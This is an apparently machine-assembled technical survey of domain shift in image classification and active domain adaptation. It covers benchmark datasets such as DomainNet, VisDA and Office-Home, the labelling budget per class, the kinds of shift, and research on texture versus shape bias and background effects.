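# Domain Shift in Image Classification and Active Domain Adaptation

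## Domain shift and active domain adaptation in outline

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. Its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of picture it was trained on. If a classifier trained on photographs is given clip art, the classes stay the same, but many of the cues it learned stop working because the drawings have outlines and flat colour where the photographs had texture, shadow and a background. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, introduced DomainNet, a dataset with both kinds of picture for the same 345 classes. When Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*, trained a network on the photographs and tested it on the clip art, it got 40.6% right. Guessing would get about 0.3% right, so much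 of what the network learned carries over, but not enough to make it reliable.

A domain is a source of images with its own look and class frequencies. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution a classifier was trained on and the one it is used on. The source domain, such as photographs, has plentiful labels, and the target domain, such as clip art, is where the classifier needs to be accurate. Labelling every target image would usually solve the problem, but it is expensive. Active domain adaptation tries to get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost by using a rule to choose a small number of target images for people to label.

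### What the classifier computes

Most networks in this field have two parts, a backbone and a classification head. *Local Context-Aware Active Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Lu and Ling, 2022) uses a typical arrangement. Its backbone is a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The backbone and a small extra layer turn each image into a vector of 256 numbers, called the image's features. In a well-trained network, similar images have nearby features. The classification head is a single layer that turns the features into one score per class.

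The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If class *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. They always add up to one (here, up to rounding), whatever the picture shows, so a high probability does not guarantee that the answer is right. On a domain the network has never seen, it can often be wrong even when its highest probability is close to one.

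Training means adjusting the network's weights to lower a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example the penalty is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. The penalty is largest when the network is confident in a wrong class. One pass through the training images is an epoch. Fine-tuning is training that starts from weights that already work for something else, usually with fewer images and smaller steps. The ImageNet backbone was itself trained on photographs, so Prabhu and colleagues avoid using DomainNet's photographs as a target domain. A network that starts from ImageNet has in effect already seen that target.

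Domain adaptation results are compared with two accuracies, both measured on the target domain. Source-only accuracy is that of a model trained on source labels alone, and the full-target reference is that of a model trained on labels for all the available target images. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, measured both for a dataset whose source domain is computer renderings of 3D models and whose target domain is objects cropped from real photographs. With AlexNet, an older and relatively shallow network, source-only accuracy was 28.1%. The same network reached 87.3% when trained on 70% of the real images and tested on the other 30%. Adaptation could therefore recover up to about 59 percentage points.

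Peng and colleagues call the higher figure the "oracle", and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call theirs the "fully-supervised upperbound" in *GALA*. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, since a model that also trains on the source images could do better.

### Who has which labels

All the kinds of domain adaptation discussed here start from a labelled source domain, but they differ in what they assume about the target. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target images have no labels, though the method may train on them (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). In semi-supervised domain adaptation, a few target images are labelled and the rest are not. Saha and colleagues (2011) made the same distinction.

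Active domain adaptation, like semi-supervised domain adaptation, ends up with a few labelled target images and many unlabelled ones. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two by timing, since the target labels are fixed from the start in the semi-supervised setting, whereas labelling and training alternate in the active setting. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish them by how the labelled images are chosen. Semi-supervised methods assume that a random subset is labelled, whereas active methods select the subset. This second criterion looks better, because *TC-ADA* (2026), a method for labelling images pixel by pixel, acquires all its target labels in a single round before adaptation begins. It still selects the images itself, so the final accuracy depends on how well it selects them.

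Ordinary active learning also selects which images to label, but it has no source domain. It typically starts with unlabelled images and a model that has not been trained on the classes, though the backbone may be pretrained, so the first selections are made with little information. In active domain adaptation, the source-trained model can already classify part of the target pool correctly, so its predictions can guide selection from the first batch.

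It also creates two new problems. Prabhu and colleagues warn that under a strong shift the model's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable, and that nobody can check them without target labels. Some classes also transfer well from the source without target labels, so labeling target examples of those classes is largely wasted effort.

### Where the idea came from

The usual citation for combining active learning with domain adaptation is *Domain Adaptation meets Active Learning* by Rai, Saha and colleagues (2010), who worked on text rather than images. They classified Amazon customer reviews as positive or negative, adapting from one type of product to another, such as from DVDs to books. They first trained the best classifier they could without any target labels. They then ran it on the target reviews one at a time, requesting a label with a probability that rose as the classifier's confidence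 fell, and updated its weights only when the label contradicted its prediction.

With 1,000 labels for book reviews, the classifier that started from weights learned on DVD reviews reached 68.2% accuracy. The same procedure reached 66.2% from weights of zero and 51.8% from random weights, where chance is 50%. The two-point lead over the zero start is within the spread between runs, but it grew to 4.6 points at 5,000 labels. In a variant, a second classifier learned to distinguish source reviews from target reviews, and the procedure did not request labels for target reviews that this classifier identified as source. This further reduced the number of labels with no visible loss of accuracy. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2007, that combined active learning and domain adaptation to distinguish the senses of a word.

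Active domain adaptation was later applied to images. In *Active Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Su, Tsai and colleagues (2019) describe their method, AADA, as the first to tackle domain adaptation and active learning jointly with neural networks on vision tasks. Like earlier work, AADA has a component that separates source from target data, but it trains this component together with the image network.

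### The procedure, round by round

The methods differ in many details, but most of them follow the same loop.

1. Train the network on all the labelled source images. Some methods also apply unsupervised adaptation at this point.
2. Run the network over every unlabelled target image and keep the features and softmax probabilities.
3. Apply a sampling strategy, the rule that picks a batch of images on the basis of those numbers. Some strategies look for images on which the model is unsure, some for images that together represent the whole pool, and many try to do both.
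4. Have people label the batch, and move those images from the unlabelled pool to the labelled target set.
5. Update the network on the source images and all the target labels so far. The simplest update is fine-tuning with cross-entropy on both.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated network, and stop when the labelling budget is spent.

Each pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round. There are several rounds because the network changes after every update. An image that the network was uncertain about in the first round may be easy to classify by the third, and labeling it then would help little.

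Sun and colleagues use a schedule that follows several earlier papers. They label 5% or 10% of the target images, in five equal batches. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the network trains for ten epochs on the source alone and then for thirty on source and target together. They add the labels at epochs 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The network trains for only two epochs between batches, and most of the training happens after the last batch is added.

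Five rounds is a convention, but Prabhu and colleagues use ten rounds of 500 labels on DomainNet, and Su and colleagues use thirty rounds of ten on handwritten digits. There is little evidence on how many rounds are best. *Active Domain Adaptation for mmWave-based HAR via Renyi Entropy-based Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes a test with a fixed total budget in which five rounds did best and more rounds did worse, perhaps because each batch had become too small. But its data are radar recordings of human movement, which may behave differently from pictures. On the shift from clip art to sketches, Prabhu and colleagues varied the batch size between 100 and 2,500 images, and their method performed well throughout. The number of rounds is probably secondary, at least for methods that already avoid picking near-duplicates within a batch.

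The first round can be an exception to the loop. Nguyen Huynh and Ta (2026), in *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage*, pick their first batch at random because their rule measures how well the labelled examples of a class cover that class. Before any target labels exist, the rule could use only source examples, which might misrepresent the target.

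Most active domain adaptation experiments simulate annotation. The datasets already have labels, which the experimenters hide and then reveal for the images the strategy picks. Annotation in a benchmark is therefore instant and free, and it always matches the dataset's labels.

Random sampling, which picks the images to label uniformly at random, is a fairly strong baseline for every strategy. On the shift from photographs to clip art, Prabhu and colleagues raised accuracy from 40.6% to 51.5% by fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen labeled images, and to 60.6% with 5,000. A sampling strategy should therefore be judged by how much it improves on random sampling.

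### What a budget of five per cent buys

Papers usually state the labeling budget as a percentage of the target images. The number of labels per class is more informative for a classifier, because the same percentage gives very different per-class counts from one dataset to the next.

VisDA has 55,388 real images in 12 classes. Five per cent of them is about 2,770 labels, or about 230 per class. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) gives image counts for the four Office-Home domains. They add up to 15,588, which matches the total in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*. The table lists these counts alongside the number of clip art images that Prabhu and colleagues use for training on DomainNet.

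| Target domain | Images to choose from | Classes | Labels at 5% | Labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, real images | 55,388 | 12 | 2,769 | 231 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 33,525 | 345 | 1,676 | 4.9 |
| Office-Home, Product | 4,439 | 65 | 222 | 3.4 |
| Office-Home, Clipart | 4,365 | 65 | 218 | 3.4 |
| Office-Home, Real-World | 4,357 | 65 | 218 | 3.4 |
| Office-Home, Art | 2,427 | 65 | 121 | 1.9 |

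VisDA has 230 labelled photographs per class, more than a hundred times as many as Office-Home's Art domain. With a pretrained backbone, VisDA's labels are enough to train a respectable 12-way classifier without using the renderings. With only two labels per class, as in Art, the network has to learn mostly from the source domain, and each label mainly corrects what it learned there.

Absolute budgets are also easier to judge as labels per class. The 1,000 labels that lifted accuracy on DomainNet's clip art by 11 points amount to about three per class, and the 5,000 that lifted it by 20 points amount to between 14 and 15. Zheng and colleagues, who adapt from several source domains at once, report results comparable to their fully supervised reference with labels for only 1% of the target. In the table's clip-art pool, 1% would be 335 images for 345 classes. So few labels cannot teach a network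 all the classes, so most of any score at that budget must come from the source images and the pretrained backbone.

Classes are also not equally common, although the averages assume they are. VisDA's real images include 10,401 cars and 2,075 knives, so a random 5% contains roughly 520 cars and 104 knives. The smaller number is still plenty of labels. In the Art domain, the smallest class has 15 images, according to Venkateswara and colleagues. A random 5% misses a class of that size in nearly half of all draws (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46).

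The Art budget is 24 images per round when split over five rounds. Art has 65 classes, so even a strategy that never picked the same class twice would need three rounds to cover them all.

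## Benchmark datasets and how much accuracy is lost on them

Labelling target images can only recover accuracy lost to domain shift, so the size of the loss limits what any sampling strategy can achieve on a dataset. Measuring the loss requires both the source-only accuracy and the full-target reference. The table gives both where researchers have published them. The VisDA figures come from Xingchao Peng and colleagues, the DomainNet figures from a later paper by Peng and colleagues, and the Office-Home figure from Zheng and colleagues.

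| Shift | Backbone and year | Source-only | Full-target reference | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, renderings to COCO photographs | AlexNet, 2017 | 28.1% | 87.3% | 59 |
| VisDA, renderings to YouTube frames | AlexNet, 2017 | 30.8% | 92.1% | 61 |
| VisDA, renderings to YouTube frames | ResNeXt-152, 2017 | 38.6% | 93.4% | 55 |
| DomainNet, average of all 30 pairs | AlexNet, 2018 | 17.8% | 58.0% | 40 |
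| DomainNet, five domains to the sixth | ResNet-101, 2018 | 32.9% | 63.0% | 30 |
| Office-Home, three domains to the fourth | ResNet-50, 2025 | 68.8% | none | unknown |

### Office-31 and Office-Home

Office-31 dates from 2010 and has 4,110 images of 31 kinds of office object. Its three domains are product pictures from Amazon's website and photographs of the same offices taken with a DSLR camera and a cheap webcam. Little changes between DSLR and Webcam except the camera, and a modern backbone loses almost no accuracy on that shift. In the DomainNet paper, Peng and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 on Office-Caltech10, a ten-class extension of Office-31 with a fourth domain. Trained on the other three domains with no adaptation, it got 99.0% on Webcam and 98.3% on DSLR. None of the adaptation methods they tried raised accuracy by much more than a percentage point.

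Adapting from DSLR to Amazon is much harder. Prabhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on the DSLR images, fine-tuned it on 30 random Amazon labels, about one per class, and reached 54.3% accuracy.

Office-Home's four domains differ in style. With a ResNet-50 trained on the other three domains together, Zheng and colleagues got 52.3% on Clipart, 64.6% on Art, 77.6% on Product and 80.7% on Real-World. They don't report the accuracy of a model trained on a fully labelled target domain because Office-Home has no separate test images. Their best results with the same backbone and labels for 1% of the target were 75.3% on Clipart and 89.6% on Real-World, so at least 23 points were recoverable on Clipart and about 9 on Real-World.

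### VisDA-2017

Peng and colleagues made VisDA's 152,397 source images by rendering 1,907 3D models, each from twenty camera angles under four light directions. The first target domain consists of real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the second consists of 72,372 crops from YouTube videos. The organisers wanted competitors to tune their methods on the COCO images and then be tested on a domain they had not tuned for.

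AlexNet reaches 99.9% accuracy on renderings it has not trained on but averages only 28.1% on the COCO photographs, with large differences between classes. Accuracy on trains is 64.4%, compared with 87.0% when the network is trained on the target domain. Accuracy falls much further for people, from 86.6% to 2.9%, and for bicycles, from 83.2% to 3.7%. Both are below the roughly 8% expected from guessing among 12 classes, so the network must be systematically mistaking people and bicycles for other classes.

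VisDA's source-only accuracy depends on the model and on which images are included. On the YouTube frames, AlexNet got 30.8% and the much deeper ResNeXt-152 got 38.6%. The three best teams in the 2017 challenge started from 45.3%, 64.3% and 63.2% before any adaptation, some of them by combining several models. The organisers had left out crops under 70 pixels high or wide. When they put 35,591 small or oddly shaped images back into the COCO domain, ResNeXt-152's source-only accuracy there fell from 41.2% to 26.3%.

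### DomainNet and its harder domains

DomainNet has six domains: photographs (called Real), clip art, paintings, sketches, infographics and Quickdraw, a set of doodles by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!". Peng and colleagues collected the first five by typing a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing wrong results, and an image stayed only if two of them agreed on it. That left 423,500 of the 1.2 million downloads. With 500 doodles per class, the total is about 596,000 images. (Their summary table has 569,010, probably a slip with two digits swapped.)

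Source-only accuracy can be low because the target looks very different from the source, or because the target is hard to classify even for a network trained on it. Comparing source-only accuracy with the full-target reference separates these causes. The next table uses Peng and colleagues' results for an AlexNet trained on photographs.

| Target domain | Trained on photographs | Trained on the target domain | Points lost |
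|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 33.9% | 57.6% | 24 |
| Clip art | 36.9% | 65.5% | 29 |
| Sketches | 23.1% | 56.3% | 33 |
| Infographics | 10.2% | 27.7% | 18 |
| Quickdraw | 4.9% | 68.0% | 63 |

Source-only accuracy is low on both infographics and Quickdraw, but for different reasons. Infographics are hard to classify even for a network trained on them, which gets only 27.7%, and a ResNet-152 gets only 36.1%. Quickdraw is easy for a network trained on doodles, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from the shift.

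The reference also depends on the number of target labels available for training. Clip art has about 97 training images per class and Quickdraw has 350, so some of Quickdraw's high reference may reflect its size. Size cannot explain the difference between the references for clip art and infographics, which have about the same number of images per class.

Peng and colleagues argue that DomainNet is difficult mainly because it has so many classes. They have some evidence, since every method they tried lost accuracy on the shift from paintings to photographs as they raised the number of classes from 20 to 345. The argument does not hold for Quickdraw, though, because AlexNet separates all 345 classes fairly well once trained on doodles.

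Active domain adaptation papers often use the four DomainNet shifts that Prabhu and colleagues chose and ranked from easy to very hard by the source-only accuracy of a ResNet-34. Their paper doesn't report that network's accuracy when trained on the fully labeled target data. The nearest substitutes are the AlexNet and ResNet-101 figures in the DomainNet paper.

| Shift | Difficulty rating | ResNet-34, source-only | AlexNet, full-target | ResNet-101, full-target |
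|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real to clip art | easy | 40.6% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Clip art to sketch | moderate | 34.7% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Sketch to painting | hard | 30.3% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| Clip art to Quickdraw | very hard | 11.9% | 68.0% | 66.8% |

The difficulty ratings change when accuracy is measured against a reference. The "moderate" shift from clip art to sketches lowers accuracy by 22 or 26 points, depending on the reference, while the "easy" shift from photographs to clip art lowers it by 25 or 29. Sketches are harder to classify, but the shift to them is no larger. The shift from clip art to Quickdraw is the largest on either measure, with a loss of about 55 points.

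More recently, Zheng and colleagues reported 32.9% source-only and 65.7% fully supervised accuracy for a ResNet-101 on DomainNet, with the other five domains as the source. Their source-only figures match the 2018 ones in every domain to the decimal place, so they probably reused them. Their supervised figure is 2.7 points higher than the 2018 ResNet-101 reference, so the gap of nearly 33 points may partly reflect better training of the supervised model. In some cases, adaptation beat full supervision. For example, with 1% of the target labels, one of their combinations got 73.5% on clip art, against 71.6% for full supervision.

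Mini-DomainNet keeps 126 of DomainNet's classes and four of its domains (clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches), which makes 12 source–target pairs. Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used it in *Regularized Transport Weights* with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only a linear classifier on top. With 50 labelled photographs, they got 62.3% accuracy starting from clip art, 71.6% from paintings and 59.0% from sketches. They report that this is 14 to 20 points higher than training on the source alone, so source-only accuracy must have been between 39% and 58%.

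In the opposite direction, from photographs to clip art, the best of four methods that reweight the source images without any target labels reached 33.2% accuracy. Prabhu and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-34 reached 40.6% on that shift with nearly three times as many classes. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but fine-tuning the backbone on the source seems to matter more here than the number of classes.

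### ImageNet variants and WILDS

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test classifiers on ImageNet classes in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R has about 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them. The source domain for both is ImageNet's photographs, so the shift is mostly in style. Both are test sets without a training split, so they have no standard reference accuracy for a model trained on fully labeled target data.

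Researchers constructed the shifts described so far by choosing contrasting kinds of images. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use, and three of its image datasets are often used.

- Camelyon17 consists of patches from tissue slides. The label records whether the central 32×32 pixels contain tumour, and the domain is the hospital, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the 302,436 training patches come from three hospitals and the 85,054 test patches from another.
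- iWildCam has 203,029 animal photographs of 182 species from 324 camera traps, by the count in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023). The traps in the test set differ from those in the training set, so the backgrounds are new to the classifier.
- FMoW has satellite images with 62 categories of building or land use. Its domains are combinations of year and region. The training images come from 11 years and the test images from two others.

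On every dataset in *WILDS*, standard training performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and the gap remained with the methods available in 2020 for handling such shifts. A later paper, *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, reports that on FMoW, standard training had higher average accuracy than every specialised method except the one the paper proposes.

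These gaps are not directly comparable with the losses on DomainNet or VisDA, because an in-distribution score from the training hospitals doesn't measure how hard the new hospital's slides are to classify. Measuring that would require training on the new hospital's labels, as the full-target reference does. The main metrics also differ. Researchers usually report average accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-region accuracy for FMoW, and, for iWildCam, macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

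The three datasets also differ in how well they fit the idea of a single target domain. Camelyon17's test set comes from one hospital, whose images have their own look, while each of FMoW's test splits mixes all five regions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that adapting a network with its own predictions helped on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW, and suggests that such methods need a systematic shift to correct.

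### When source and target accuracy rise together

A network that is more accurate than another on the source domain is often more accurate on the target too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how regular this relationship is by measuring a wide range of models on both test data like their training data and shifted test data. When each model is plotted by its two accuracies, the points lie close to a line. Changing the architecture, the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it. This held on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten classes), on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and on FMoW and iWildCam. The correlations were stronger than existing domain adaptation theory would predict.

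The line makes it possible to choose between networks without target labels, because the one with the best source accuracy will probably also be best on the target. This is useful when the aim is to label as few target images as possible. However, even a model high on the line can still lose many points of accuracy between the two test sets.

Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern is weaker on some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, such as added noise, and on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is more worrying because medical labels are expensive, so a way to choose a model with few new labels would help most there. To explain the difference, they propose a simple model with Gaussian data, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, or how the features vary together.

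VisDA probably breaks the pattern simply because its source images are too easy to classify. AlexNet already classifies 99.9% of the renderings correctly, so a stronger network can barely improve on that. Yet source-only accuracy on the YouTube frames ranged from 31% to 64% across the networks in the challenge. When networks all score close to 100% on the source, their source accuracy can't predict which will do better on the target, even if it can at lower accuracies.

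A stronger backbone may improve target accuracy only slightly. On the shift from photographs to clip art, source-only accuracy was 36.9% for AlexNet in the DomainNet paper and 40.6% for the ResNet-34 of Prabhu and colleagues. From clip art to Quickdraw, it was 10.5% for AlexNet and 11.9% for ResNet-34. These comparisons are rough because the two teams trained differently, but they suggest that a deeper network of the same general type does not remove a large shift.

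### Flaws in the datasets

DomainNet has wrong labels despite 2,500 hours of checking. Prabhu and colleagues say it has "significant label noise" and attribute the small differences between methods on it to that noise. One likely reason for the noise is that annotators removed outliers from the search results for one class at a time, which is easier than choosing the right class out of 345. A picture that shows two kinds of object could pass the check under both names. Guo and colleagues removed duplicate images and images with conflicting labels from mini-DomainNet. Duplicates matter for active learning because if one copy is in the pool and the other in the test set, labelling the first reveals the label of the second. Most papers that report DomainNet results do not mention such cleaning, so small differences between their results may come from which images they kept.

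Office-31 is small, with an average of 1,370 images per domain, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 14 images. Prabhu and colleagues ran each method three times, adapting from DSLR to Amazon. With 30 labels, their method and its closest rival differed by 2 points, and each had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. An improvement of that size on Office-31 is weak evidence that a method is better unless it also appears on other datasets.

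Rankings of methods on small datasets can also be misleading. When Peng and colleagues varied the number of classes on the shift from paintings to photographs, the adaptation method Self-Ensembling was the best of the methods they tested when there were few classes and the worst when there were more than 150. Its ranking on a dataset the size of Office-31 would therefore not have predicted its ranking on DomainNet.

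Some benchmarks have little accuracy left to recover. Many methods had reached about 90% on Office-31 by 2018. The winner of the VisDA challenge got 92.8% on the YouTube frames without using any target labels, which is about what a network trained on those frames achieves. Peng and colleagues proposed testing on the COCO photographs instead because they were harder. On a source-target pair where adaptation without labels already matches a network trained on the target domain, even a perfect sampling strategy would look no better than a random one.

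The head start that an ImageNet backbone has on photographs also affects VisDA, because every team in the challenge started from ImageNet weights. The rules barred teams from exploiting the relations between ImageNet's classes and the challenge's own, but Peng and colleagues still thought pretraining made the problem considerably easier. They point out that fields such as medical imaging have no comparable set of labelled images to start from.

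The concern is greater for backbones that learn from web data. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text, was trained on 400 million image–text pairs (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Modality Separation*). Most of DomainNet came from image searches for a class name plus a style, so many of its pictures probably sat on web pages next to text that named both, like the pairs CLIP learned from. If CLIP trained on some of these pictures, its accuracy on DomainNet, even with no labelled examples, would overstate how well it handles a new domain, such as images from a private archive.

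## Why accuracy falls in a new domain

A source and a target domain can differ in what the images look like, how common each class is, or which label is correct for a given image. Each difference lowers a classifier's accuracy in a different way, and target labels help more with some than with others.

### Three kinds of shift

Mathematically, a domain is a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of drawing an image x together with a label y. It can be split in two ways:

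P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how likely each image is, P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given image, P(y) is the frequency of each class, and P(x | y) describes what images of a class look like.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, sketches of teapots look different from photographs of teapots, but the label "teapot" fits both. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. If coyotes become more common near a wildlife camera, they appear in a larger share of the pictures but look much the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same image should get a different label.

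Wildlife photography also provides a real case of concept shift. In Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over 3 million African wildlife photographs, a group of up to ten frames sometimes shares one species label, even if the animal appears in only a few of them. As a result, an empty frame can be labeled as an animal. The same frame would be labeled "empty" in the dataset introduced by *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where each frame is labeled separately.

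*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) lists covariate shift and label shift as common assumptions, but the two usually can't both hold. Suppose a blurred night image fits a coyote and a bobcat equally well. If the two animals are equally common, the probability that it shows a coyote is 50%. If coyotes are nine times as common, it is 90%. The change in class frequencies has changed P(y | x), which covariate shift assumes stays fixed.

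Under covariate shift, the right answer for every image stays the same, but accuracy can still fall because a network learns only from the images it sees. One standard remedy is to weight each source image by how much more likely it is in the target domain than in the source. Guo and colleagues point out that these weights are hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, and that large weights make the result depend on a few images. Weighting photographs helps very little when the target domain is sketches, because practically no photograph could pass for a sketch and the network has to extrapolate.

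Camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes, combine all three kinds of shift. The background, the lighting and sometimes the camera change from one location to the next, so P(x) changes. Each location also has its own mix of species, so P(y) changes. The class "bird" covers many species, so P(x | y) can differ too. When a frame is too dark or blurred for biologists to identify the animal, they use the label from neighbouring frames. The right label then depends partly on information outside the image, and a classifier's best guess depends on which animals live nearby.

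### Texture and shape

These definitions describe how the data change, but not why a particular network loses accuracy as a result. Much of the explanation lies in the cues the network learned. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the label in the source domain, whether or not it would work elsewhere.

The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A convolutional neural network (CNN), such as AlexNet or a ResNet, scans an image with small filters. The team first showed silhouettes and edge drawings of objects to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet, and the networks did far worse than the people. But the networks had not been trained on drawings, so this could have been a general failure on unfamiliar pictures rather than a sign of which cue they used.

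They therefore made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, using style transfer to repaint each object with the texture of something from a different class, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of noise, and picked one of 16 categories. The networks' ImageNet predictions were mapped to the same categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 42.9% of AlexNet's.

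To test whether the architecture or the training images caused this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Shape still predicted the class in the new dataset, but texture no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of photographs but only 16.4% of repainted images. One trained only on the repainted images reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Its share of shape answers was also higher, at 81%.

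The same network can therefore learn shape, but training on ordinary photographs doesn't require it to. A CNN limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the repainted version.

Later researchers accept that the training images matter but question how well the cue-conflict test measures a preference for texture. Style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object, so the test images contain more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background faded from white towards the original texture.

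Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have led them to favour shape. In their own test, they removed or reduced one cue at a time in ordinary images. They shuffled a 3×3 grid of patches to destroy global shape, shuffled a 6×6 grid to destroy local shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, and converted it to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

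| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With less texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape. But by their measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so some of the apparent insensitivity to texture may come from removing less of it. The comparison between networks is more reliable because all were tested on the same altered images, though modern training methods may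 include alterations that resemble the shuffle.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with the original images. ImageNet-trained CNNs that could choose among all their classes named the shape correctly only 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so the ratio between the two is weak evidence of what a network normally uses. Kim and colleagues built a new set from objects that people can recognise by shape alone, such as clocks, or by texture alone, such as strawberries. On these images ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture preference, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old set.

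Newer backbones rely less on local detail. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests 86 networks on pairs of images built from the same 16 patches, which form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scored a point only if it recognised both. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, and one from SigLIP, which learns from pairs of images and text, scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (76.4% and 75.0%). Training on repainted images, which raises the share of shape answers in the cue-conflict test, had little or no effect on this score.

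Whether the older networks rely on "texture" or "local shape" depends largely on how the two terms are defined. These studies agree that a CNN with standard ImageNet training gets much of its accuracy from small patches. Many active domain adaptation papers use such a CNN as their backbone, often a ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. DINOv2, which is trained without labels, and models trained on image–text pairs rely more than these CNNs on the overall arrangement of parts. Kim and colleagues also found that, within both families, the models most sensitive to both shape and texture were the most accurate on ImageNet, so ignoring texture altogether would not be an improvement.

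Which cues are useful also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of image and found that those trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. A colour change caused by different staining at another hospital would therefore probably reduce accuracy more for a tissue classifier than for a classifier of everyday objects.

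### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Cows usually stand on grass, so grass is good evidence for a cow in most photographs. In an example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial recognition service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water and seashore but not cow.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measures how accuracy falls at new locations, using 57,868 camera-trap images of 15 animal classes from 20 locations in the American Southwest. It trains an Inception-v3 CNN, starting from ImageNet weights, on images taken on even days at ten locations, then tests it on odd-day images from the same locations and on images from nine new ones. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes within a location, and no photographer chooses the framing.

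When Beery and colleagues classified whole images, the error was 19.1% at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 21.9 points to 11.5, which suggests that the background accounts for much of it, but cropping also enlarges the animal, and that may help by itself. Even with the crops, the error more than doubled at new locations, where the lighting, camera and viewing angle still differed. The species mix was similar overall in the familiar and new groups, so Beery and colleagues doubt that class frequencies explain the gap.

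Similar tests exist for CLIP, but what they measure is less clear. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP classified the animals without labelled examples and was much less accurate on uncommon backgrounds.

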